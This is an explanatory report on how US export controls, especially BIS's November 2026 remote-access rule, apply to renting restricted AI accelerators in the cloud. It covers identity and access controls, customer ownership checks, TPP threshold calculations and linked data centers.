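# Controlling who can use export-restricted AI chips in the cloud through identity, access and configuration controls

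## How renting a chip differs from shipping one

Export controls are a government's limits on which goods may leave the country, where they may go and who may have them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS has tightened the EAR in steps since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for artificial intelligence, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those controls took the usual form of requiring a licence to send a chip across a border or pass it on abroad.

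A company can sign in over the internet to a data center in another country and train a model on chips that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat this as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to bring its treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies.

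Renting a chip can also be faster than shipping one. A shipment has a consignee, an address and a freight document, while a rental can begin in minutes. Under the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an essential feature of cloud computing is that customers can obtain computing power without dealing with anyone at the provider (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*). The provider therefore has to find out whatever it needs to know about a customer before allowing self-service access.

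### The chip, and three ways to rent it

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train AI models and to run them once trained (inference). Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units and Amazon's Trainium (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST draft). Data centers pack these chips densely into servers and connect the servers with very fast networks, so tens of thousands of chips can work on one model.

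Only some AI chips in the cloud are restricted accelerators, meaning chips, or servers containing them, that need a US export licence for some destinations, customers or uses. The main entries in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. An important measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

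Providers give customers different amounts of control over the chips they rent. Mell and Grance distinguish three service models. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and runs whatever software it likes, including the operating system. In platform as a service, the customer runs its own applications on a system the provider manages. In software as a service, the customer uses the provider's application. For AI chips, a more useful division is between virtual machines, bare-metal servers and managed AI services, because the provider can see and block different things in each.

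A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. It runs on a hypervisor, a layer of the provider's software that passes data and instructions between the virtual machines and the physical hardware. Hu, Iorga and colleagues (2020) write in *General Access Control Guidance for Cloud Systems* that the provider's administrators control access to the virtual machines, hypervisor, storage and network, while the customer owns the operating system and everything above it. The provider can therefore see which physical server a virtual machine occupies, cap its resources and shut it down. The provider should not read the data inside, but its administrators might be able to if the data is unencrypted, and Hu and colleagues want providers to flag such cases and tell the customer. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the provider from reading the data at all, by keeping it encrypted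 and isolated in protected hardware even while the chip works on it.

Bare-metal rental is also a kind of IaaS, but the customer gets the whole physical server, with no provider hypervisor. The provider keeps control of the network around the server and, usually, the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard. Guo and Tomlinson describe how administrators use this controller to monitor a server and switch its power off and on, whatever operating system the server runs. They also warn that full access to a bare-metal server can let an attacker tamper with firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, in ways that survive a complete reinstallation. For export control, the bigger problem may be that a customer with a thousand such servers can install its own job scheduler and admit its own users, while the provider's records show only one customer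 using a thousand servers.

In a managed AI service, the customer sends prompts to a model or supplies data for a training job. The provider's software handles everything else, and the customer is never given a machine. Inference requests typically pass through an AI gateway, a checkpoint that routes them to servers. Guo and Tomlinson write that such a gateway can, among other things, count usage, limit the rate of requests and filter content. They also note that security and audit rules often require the provider to log both requests and responses. A provider of a managed service can refuse a single prompt, whereas a provider renting out bare metal may have little choice except to cut off the server.

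Cloud providers see the least of a customer's work when the customer rents the rawest computing capacity. But Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that any IaaS provider still knows the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, because it bills for them, and generally knows how the chips are networked, because the customer ordered them that way.

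### What happens when somebody starts a training job

Suppose a company that makes crop-surveying drones has opened an account with a cloud provider and received a tenant, a separate space in the provider's cloud with its own accounts, data and resources. On a Friday evening, one of its engineers wants to train an image model on 64 accelerators.

She signs in with a password and a security key. In a step called authentication, the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system matches these credentials to a principal, which is any person, program or machine that can sign in and make requests. She then asks for the 64 chips and for access to a store of photographs, and the system checks whether its policies allow this, a step called authorisation. AWS's *How IAM works*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud, describes the same order. Hu and colleagues break an access rule into a subject,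 an operation and an object, with conditions such as time and place. For example, a rule might allow this engineer to create training jobs in this project, from the office network, on up to 64 chips.

The engineer's request goes to the control plane, the systems through which people create, change and delete resources. These systems are separate from the servers that run the jobs. In Guo and Tomlinson's plan of an AI data center, most of the control plane is in a "management zone" that holds identity management, job scheduling, server configuration and auditing. The scheduler finds eight free servers with eight accelerators each and starts the job. The job then signs in as a separate principal so that it can read the photographs and save its results while she is asleep.

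The servers start in a baseline configuration, which NIST's glossary defines as a set of specifications that an organisation has formally reviewed and agreed on, and can change only through a change-control procedure. Here the baseline might include an approved operating system, network rules that keep other tenants out, and logging switched on. If somebody later turns logging off, the provider can detect the change by comparing the server with the baseline.

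By Monday morning, 60 hours later, the drone company has used 3,840 chip-hours and has its model. Every check worked, but none of them established who owns the company.

### The chain from company to chip

A provider responsible for restricted accelerators has to keep five things linked in its records: the legal company, its tenant, the principals in that tenant, the workloads they start and the chips those workloads run on. The contract links the company to the tenant, together with a know-your-customer (KYC) file that records who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. The account directory links the tenant to its principals. Request logs link each principal to its workloads, and the scheduler's records, read with the hardware inventory, link each workload to particular chips.

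The provider needs to be able to follow this chain in both directions, so that it can name the companies using a given rack of chips and count the chips a given company is using. It can do neither if any link between the records is missing.

Ordinary identity and access management (IAM) covers the middle of the chain, from tenant to workload. It is designed mainly to keep intruders out of a customer's account, on the assumption that the customer should have one. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as establishing that whoever is signing in controls the secrets used to sign in. It sets three levels of assurance. The highest requires phishing resistance, a cryptographic key that the user cannot export, and two separate factors. This level gives "very high confidence" that the person signing in controls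 an authenticator tied to the account.

The same guidelines state that the levels protect against theft of credentials but are not meant to protect against a user who willingly shares them, and that very few technical controls can detect such sharing. Most businesses can tolerate this gap because their customers seldom want strangers in their accounts. Under export controls, however, the customer may be the one trying to evade the rule. A front company has good reason to share its credentials, and a stronger login does little to stop it.

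Checking an engineer's passport doesn't establish who her employer is. The overview volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) uses "person" only for natural persons. A provider can fully follow the guidelines' rules for proving identity and learn nothing about who owns the engineer's company. The guidelines also mostly leave out machine-to-machine authentication, which a training job that runs for days depends on.

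The gap matters because, according to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule covers companies based on where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered. A customer is covered if that place is Macau or a country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. An engineer at the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company can sign in from Singapore, with a Singaporean passport and a valid security key, and still be working for a covered customer. A Dutch company does not become a covered customer because an employee signs in from Shanghai.

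An IAM log can show that a principal started a job without showing which physical chips the job used. The scheduler holds that information, and on bare metal the scheduler may belong to the customer. Matching jobs to chips has also become harder. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that several customers did not usually share an accelerator, but Guo and Tomlinson, in 2026, describe data centers that may divide single accelerators into fractions to keep them busy.

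### The argument that renting is easier to control

In the best-known comparison of renting and shipping chips, a December 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan argued that renting through the cloud gives a government finer control. At the time, export controls did not stop companies in China from renting chips they could not buy.

| What a government may want to control | Shipped chip | Cloud access |
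|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, but not where the chip goes next | The provider can restrict access by place or jurisdiction, if it checks its users well enough |
| End user | Only up to the first sale | The provider can keep verifying customers and refuse those who fail |
| End use | Nothing after the sale | The volume of computing hints at the scale of the project |
| Later changes | Nothing after export | The provider can restrict or stop access at any time |

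They added that a government that discovers a shipped chip has been diverted can still punish the diversion, for instance with sanctions, and that future chips might have built-in mechanisms that limit who uses them and how.

The bottom row is the most secure, because a provider can turn off a machine it runs, while a seller cannot recall a chip from a warehouse abroad. The rows on country and end user depend on the chain. Heim and Egan's summary includes the condition about checking users, but the fuller version of the table later in their comment omits it. Without that condition, the provider can control access only by the country a customer claims to come from.

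The paper's case on end use is weaker, as it partly concedes. A provider can ask what a customer intends to do, but the answer is hard to verify, and confidential computing can make it technically impossible to look. The paper proposes inferring the use from outside, without opening the customer's code or data. Training produces heavy traffic among many chips inside one cluster, whereas inference sends a regular stream of output to many addresses and may slow down at night. The paper calls this early research and aims it at very large training runs, above 10^26 operations, a threshold from an executive order then in force. It estimates that such a run would occupy about 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices. Any provider would notice a customer that large, but the remote-access rule also covers far smaller ones.

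Heim and Egan also warned that shell companies could hide the real customer, so they wanted providers to collect the names of a company's key staff and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A customer could also stay under a threshold by splitting its work among several providers. To counter this, Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

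They advised BIS to restrict particular organisations, such as those on its Entity List of parties subject to special licence requirements, but not whole countries for the time being. They feared that a blanket ban would push customers towards less regulated providers and weaken American ones. BIS has since chosen a test based on headquarters, which also covers companies that appear on no list. A provider can screen a name against a list in seconds, but to apply the new test it has to find the customer's ultimate owner.

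## The legal duties on a provider that rents out restricted chips

When BIS first considered cloud computing, it did not matter who owned the customer. In October 2008 BIS received a letter about how the EAR applied to companies that sell computing capacity for storing data or running programs. BIS (2009) replied the following January with the advisory opinion that placed such services outside the EAR. An advisory opinion is a letter that applies the regulations to one set of facts. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins quotes BIS's reasoning that when a customer sends the results of its computing abroad, the provider "would not be the 'exporter'".

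In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS concluded that a provider needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network. A third opinion, in 2014, covered "cloud-based storefronts", where people use software on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS (2014) built on the 2009 conclusion and found that this was not an export of software either. Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 opinion with letting online software services grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat every customer's session as a possible export. They also point out that each opinion depends on its particular facts and that BIS never meant the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

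BIS wrote all three letters years before it began to control AI chips in 2022, when they came to matter far more.

### How § 744.24 works

The remote-access rule of November 2026 narrows the old position without entirely reversing it, as Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS still licenses the supply of the chip, not its rental, but whether a supplier needs a licence now depends on who will rent it. Lawyers call this kind of rule an end-use control.

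The rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips when there is "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a covered customer. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is one example of a covered customer.

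Under the EAR's general definitions, an export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. Cloud providers need to watch closely for in-country transfers, because one can happen without the server being moved.

Morrison Foerster list the items the rule covers as those under entries 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately under 3A090.c, together with related ".z" items and the associated software and technology. The rule covers many chips that never pass through the United States, because the EAR also apply to certain foreign-made products of US technology. A US-origin chip also remains covered when it is built into a foreign server. The EAR normally exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled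 US content, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. Leaving the ownership question off a sign-up form therefore doesn't protect a provider. An exporter selling to a data center has to consider the data center's customers too. A provider that made honest checks, followed up the warning signs and was still deceived by forged ownership papers is in a much better position than one that never asked, although an investigator may later disagree about what counted as a warning sign.

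**Direct and indirect access.** A Chinese company that signs a contract with the data center has direct access. "Indirect" access would most naturally include renting the servers through a reseller, and "to or for" seems to cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. In both cases, the customer named in the provider's contract may have no Chinese owner.

The control applies only when total access exceeds 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several that the operator runs as a linked whole. The drone company's 64 accelerators would fall well below that threshold, so on their own they would not trigger the control even if the company's parent were in Shenzhen.

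A change in who uses the chips after export can create a new licence requirement. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt buys several thousand accelerators for European customers, and nobody needs a licence under § 744.24 at that point. A year later, the Dublin subsidiary of a Shenzhen company asks to rent enough of them to pass the threshold. The operator now needs a licence before it starts the service, even though the chips haven't moved and the original sale was lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original transaction.

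BIS puts this later duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". One company may own the building, another the servers and a third the cloud service that customers use. Their contracts should settle who checks the customers and who applies for the licence, because the company that has the customer records may not be the one that has the chips.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show, because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to large Chinese retail and social media companies, which run such systems abroad.

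The exemption is also hard to police because it depends on what the chips are doing, and the same cluster can train a recommender one day and a language model the next. A provider renting out bare-metal servers may have only the customer's word for how they are used. A provider that relies on the exemption would be wise to put the customer's stated use in the contract and to keep the exempt capacity separate from everything else the customer rents.

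BIS will consider licence applications to rent out restricted chips case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for chips sold to covered customers' operations outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan that wants to buy a large cluster should therefore expect a refusal, but BIS would review case by case a Japanese operator's application to rent the same cluster to that subsidiary.

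**Existing services.** A data center that was already providing this much computing power to covered customers before the rule came out must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November 2026). An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

BIS probably chose this penalty, rather than declaring the continued service a violation, because the control applies to exports, reexports and transfers. If the chips arrived and the service began before the rule, none of these has happened since, so BIS has no new event to license. It can still refuse the operator its next shipment, which is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying newer chips. BIS states the recommender exemption directly after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that existing recommender services need no licence either.

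### Chips inside the United States

BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule, but to data centers "wherever located" in its fuller explanation. Read alone, the second phrase would include data centers in the United States.

§ 744.24 is better read as not covering a chip that stays in the United States. A chipmaker that sells accelerators to a data center in Virginia has not exported them. If the data center later rents them to a Chinese company, there is no transfer (in-country) either, because the EAR define that as a change within a foreign country. On this reading, "wherever located" means that no foreign country is exempt. The reading rests on the definitions, and no court has tested it, but it fits the old opinions, under which the rental itself is not an export.

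A Shenzhen company could rent ten thousand accelerators in Virginia without anyone needing a § 744.24 licence, while the same rental in Frankfurt would need one. A US operator still needs a licence if it later ships those chips to a foreign site that will serve covered customers above the threshold. An operator whose US and foreign sites work as one linked system should also ask BIS whether computing power at the US sites counts towards the total.

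Other controls can apply to a US data center. In a May 2025 policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, BIS warned that a licence may be necessary when a party knows that a cloud provider will train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers shipments of chips, changes in their use, and "support" by US persons, which can include performing a contract or a service. Support does not have to involve moving a chip, so the warning can apply to an American company renting out servers in Virginia.

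Unlike § 744.24, the statement sets no threshold of computing power, so it can cover even a small job. It is narrower than § 744.24 in that the provider has to know about the weapons or intelligence use, and a provider will seldom know this if the customer wants to hide it. Under the headquarters test in the 2026 rule, BIS does not have to prove what the model was for.

### The Remote Access Security Act

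A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would address the gap more directly by giving BIS authority to regulate remote access itself, including access to chips inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. As of 20 March 2026, it was waiting in the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

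The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from a different location. The access may be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not mention AI chips, so BIS could apply it to many other items covered by the EAR. A Senate version refers more specifically to training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

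If the bill passed, BIS would still have to create the licence requirement through regulations that state which items and users need a licence and how it will judge applications.

Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, argued for it by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models remotely on advanced chips. Eight months after Latham & Watkins reported that statement, BIS created a licence requirement without the bill. The requirement is compatible with McCormick's statement because BIS used its existing power over the chip and its end use. But an operator challenging § 744.24 in court might well quote him.

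### The other duties, and who owes them

A provider can be clear of § 744.24 and still need a licence.

The oldest of these other duties, in force since 17 November 2023, is to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a covered customer, even outside China and the other D:5 countries. BIS later moved part of this requirement into its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and exporters reasonably asked whether the older duty had gone too.

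BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to every destination outside the United States when the chips are for a covered customer, unless a licence exception is available. The guidance sets no minimum quantity. A provider has this duty when it sells used servers to such a customer, or when it imports servers that the customer will own and keep in the provider's building. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

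The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, and with it the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, which accounts for much of § 744.24's reach.

Part 744 parties are people and organisations barred from receiving some or all controlled items, for example through the Entity List. They can be anywhere, including countries outside Group D:5. For now, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list does not automatically share its parent's restrictions. BIS published a rule in September 2025 applying these restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension lapse,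 providers will need ownership information for this duty as well, because checking a name against the list will no longer be enough.

Most of these list controls apply to the receipt of items. Under the 2009 opinion's reasoning, computing time is not an item, so renting a few chips to a listed company may not breach the Entity List rules. But the May 2025 policy statement may still apply, and so may Treasury sanctions, which can forbid the service outright.

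Advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, regardless of their future users' nationality. BIS considers these countries to have a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips sent there may end up somewhere they should not. It exempts chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter files reports. A local operator in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor there may not. The American company still has to comply with § 744.24 if it rents those chips to covered customers.

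BIS can add countries to the five. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion of the rule with consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

Different conditions apply to some chips sold to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, allows case-by-case review of export applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify, among other things, that no prohibited Part 744 party will get remote access to the chips. It must get much of this assurance from the recipient in China, so a Chinese cloud company that wants H200s takes on duties regarding its own customers.

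BIS also attaches conditions to individual deals, so a provider whose licence carries them has to read the licence as well as the regulations. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer requirements through such conditions, country by country or case by case. When the administration announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

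| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.24, new chips | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers them | Before supply, with knowledge that the data center will serve covered customers above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| § 744.24, change of use | The data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer | Before covered customers' access passes the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
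| § 744.24, existing service | A data center that was above the threshold before the rule | Licence in hand by 17 February 2027 | 19 November 2026 |
| Chips for covered customers | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers them | Before supply to any place outside the United States | 17 November 2023 |
| Part 744 parties | Whoever supplies a controlled item | Before a barred party receives it | Depends on the listing |
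| Five-country licences | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips | Before supply to or within the country; reports instead for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent | 19 November 2026 |
| January 2026 conditions | The exporter, with assurances from the recipient | When applying to sell qualifying chips to China or Macau | 15 January 2026 |

Several rows can apply to one shipment. A Malaysian operator that buys accelerators to rent to a Chinese company needs permission because of both the country and the customer.

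### What the law requires of access controls

BIS can write rules in the EAR that are precise enough for an engineer to implement. Since 2016, § 734.18 has let a company send or store unclassified controlled technology through the cloud without making an export, if it uses end-to-end encryption with modules that meet a named federal standard, or an equally effective method, and does not intentionally store the data in a D:5 country. But this provision covers the data that customers put in the cloud and does not govern who may use a chip.

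For chip rental, BIS asks data centers, foundries and chip exporters for "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. That describes an inquiry into a company. In its summary of the rule BIS does not prescribe a method of signing in, a kind of log or a server setting. (In 2024 the Commerce Department separately proposed rules for US cloud providers on identifying foreign customers.)

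The January 2026 conditions go further. The recipient must have know-your-customer procedures that prevent remote access by barred parties, and the exporter must describe those procedures to BIS. The exporter must also list the intended remote users with a connection to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorisation. Barred parties also may not have remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A provider could therefore break this last condition by selling a barred company access to a model trained on the chips, even if it kept that company off its servers.

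Even here, BIS specifies results but not how to achieve them, so a provider has to work out which IAM and configuration measures would work.

A provider can tell whether it has passed the licensing threshold only if it records each customer's ultimate parent, links that record to the customer's tenant and counts the chips the tenant can reach. If it finds out only from the monthly bill, it may already have needed a licence, so it needs a limit that blocks any request from a covered customer that would take the total over the threshold. Because access may be indirect, the provider also has to ask resellers who their customers are.

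Other measures are more a matter of judgment. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which may keep one busy site from causing the others to be counted in the total. In March 2026, with the Remote Access Security Act in mind, Latham & Watkins suggested that companies consider IAM, audit logging, and screening by location and IP address. These precautions are sensible, but location screening does not reveal who owns the customer.

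BIS should say more about what it expects from providers. Careful and careless providers alike can justify almost any reasonable set of controls as "robust due diligence", and they won't know whether BIS agrees until something has gone wrong.

### The dispute over past deployments

BIS calls § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster objects to another part of the rule, where the firm says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave covered customers remote access. If one of those deployments needed a licence and had none, the companies involved may have broken the law even if they stop now, and the money at stake could be considerable.

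Under the older control, a company needs a licence to send chips abroad when they are *for* a covered customer, and much may depend on how broadly "for" is read. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought a thousand accelerators in 2024 because a Chinese company had already agreed to rent all of them. On a broad reading, the chips were for the Chinese company, and the shipment needed a licence. On a narrow reading, they were for the operator, which owned and ran them, and the Chinese company received only a service.

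The narrow reading has the longer history. BIS had stated in two opinions that computing capacity was outside the EAR. According to Wiley, before the new rule the controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. A sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act said publicly that BIS lacked the authority to control remote access. It is also hard to see why BIS needed § 744.24 for dedicated clusters if the older control already covered them.

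The broad reading still has some support. The opinions dealt with the provider's service and did not decide what an exporter must do when it ships restricted hardware for a known Chinese user. The May 2025 policy statement also warned the industry that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence in some circumstances. A cluster that an operator bought, designed and reserved for one Chinese tenant looks much more like a disguised sale than a general cloud with Chinese customers does.

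BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that, until further notice, "bona fide" data center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of that guidance. This did not excuse past shipments that lacked a necessary licence. Crowell & Moring advise companies examining possible past violations to consider voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports itself to BIS. A provider with a large Chinese tenant from before the rule should take legal advice on this before it files a licence application that describes the arrangement in detail.

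### The case for the rule and against it

BIS's main argument is that computing power is what matters, wherever the user is. Advanced models can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and a company can train or run them on rented chips just as it can on its own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued during the debate on the Remote Access Security Act that China's AI ambitions "are being fueled by its access to American chips" in data centers outside China. If the government is right to stop a Chinese company from buying a cluster in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the same company rent that cluster for five years.

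This argument strongly supports some control on rental, but it gives less support to the exact line BIS has drawn, because § 744.24 does not cover the same cluster if it is in Virginia. The United States can watch and pressure a data center on its own soil more easily than one abroad, which may justify some difference. But a customer can avoid the licence requirement by choosing an American data center and still get the computing power. The rule may partly work by moving Chinese demand to the United States.

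The headquarters test covers unlisted subsidiaries that a list would miss, and BIS does not need to prove what the customer was doing. But it treats a Chinese drug company and a military contractor alike until BIS has considered an application. The threshold and the recommender exemption exclude some harmless uses, though the exemption is an obvious one for a determined customer to claim falsely.

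Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a broad restriction can push customers towards providers that the United States regulates less, and that warning still applies. BIS has reduced the risk by applying its rules to the chip wherever it is in the world, so a foreign provider using American technology has the same duty as an American one. BIS has less influence over a provider that uses other chips or no longer expects to buy chips from American companies.

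Operators' more immediate complaint is that they have little time to comply with a rule that may still change. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites in particular. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and existing services need their licences four weeks later. By then, an operator has to identify its covered customers, measure what they use and get BIS's approval.

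## Measuring the compute given to covered customers

An operator needs a licence under § 744.24 once the computing power available to its covered customers exceeds 12 million TPP. Operators usually count chips, servers and hours, so they first have to convert what they rent out into TPP.

### From a datasheet to TPP

The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

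TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. Datasheets normally count each one as two operations, so the advertised figure already includes the factor of 2, and doubling it again would make the result twice as large as it should be. The bit length is the size in bits of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied.

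If a chip can work at several bit lengths, TPP is calculated with the one that gives the highest value. The calculation must also use the chip's rate for dense operations. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern, and makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" rate because it is twice as high.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H200, a chip it announced in 2023, lists a sparse rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The dense rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. This is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which put the H200 below 21,000 TPP when it relaxed its policy on sales to China.

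Nvidia rates a server with eight of its next-generation B200 chips at 72,000 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second, so each chip has a dense rate of 4,500 trillion and a TPP of 36,000. The TPP of the later B300 must be calculated at 4 bits instead, because Nvidia made that chip especially fast at 4 bits. It performs about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 54,000.

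A provider can therefore give covered customers 757 H200s (11,984,824 TPP) without exceeding the threshold, but a 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656 TPP. If it used B200s instead, it could give them only 333. Rounding can cause mistakes this close to the threshold. For example, a provider that recorded the H200 as 15,800 TPP would wrongly conclude that 759 chips were allowed. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 full servers.

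In a fleet with different types of chips, the provider adds up the chips' TPP rather than counting chips. The total should probably include unrestricted chips, because BIS describes the threshold as a volume of computing power, and weaker chips add to that volume too.

The new threshold is low by the standards of a national AI industry. It is about 1.5% of the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each of many countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that allowance to roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

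But 757 H200s are enough to train a large model within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, export versions of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same speed per chip, 757 chips would take about five months. TPP measures a rate, so a customer that stays just under the threshold for a year gets far more computing than one that uses twice the threshold for a month.

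### Two tenants and two data centers

Suppose a provider has H200s in two Japanese data centers, one in Tokyo and one in Osaka. Tenant A, a Singapore company, wants 400 chips in Tokyo. Tenant B, which is headquartered in China and plainly a covered customer, wants 400 in Osaka. Tenant A's ultimate parent is also headquartered in China, but the provider discovers this only by tracing Tenant A's owners.

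Each tenant would have 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. Counted together, they would have 12,665,600 TPP, and the provider would have to take back 43 chips to get below the threshold. Whether the provider has to count them together depends on how it runs the sites and how BIS interprets its rule.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked when a network joins them into "a unified whole" that pools resources, spreads work among the sites and keeps copies of data across them. A digital connection can be enough to link them.

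Some sites obviously fit this description. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that one company joined two data centers 83 kilometres apart with optical fibre from the network company Zayo and now sells them as one logical cluster. More operators are likely to build this way. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single buildings, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to spread them across regions.

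At the other extreme, two sites that share only a sales team and a billing system are hardly a unified whole. Most cloud providers are somewhere in between. The provider in Japan might copy customers' files from Tokyo to Osaka every night but never run one job across both sites. Read literally, the definition requires shared resources and balanced workloads as well as replicated data, so nightly backups alone shouldn't link the sites. If the scheduler also sends new jobs to whichever site is less busy, the provider should assume they are linked.

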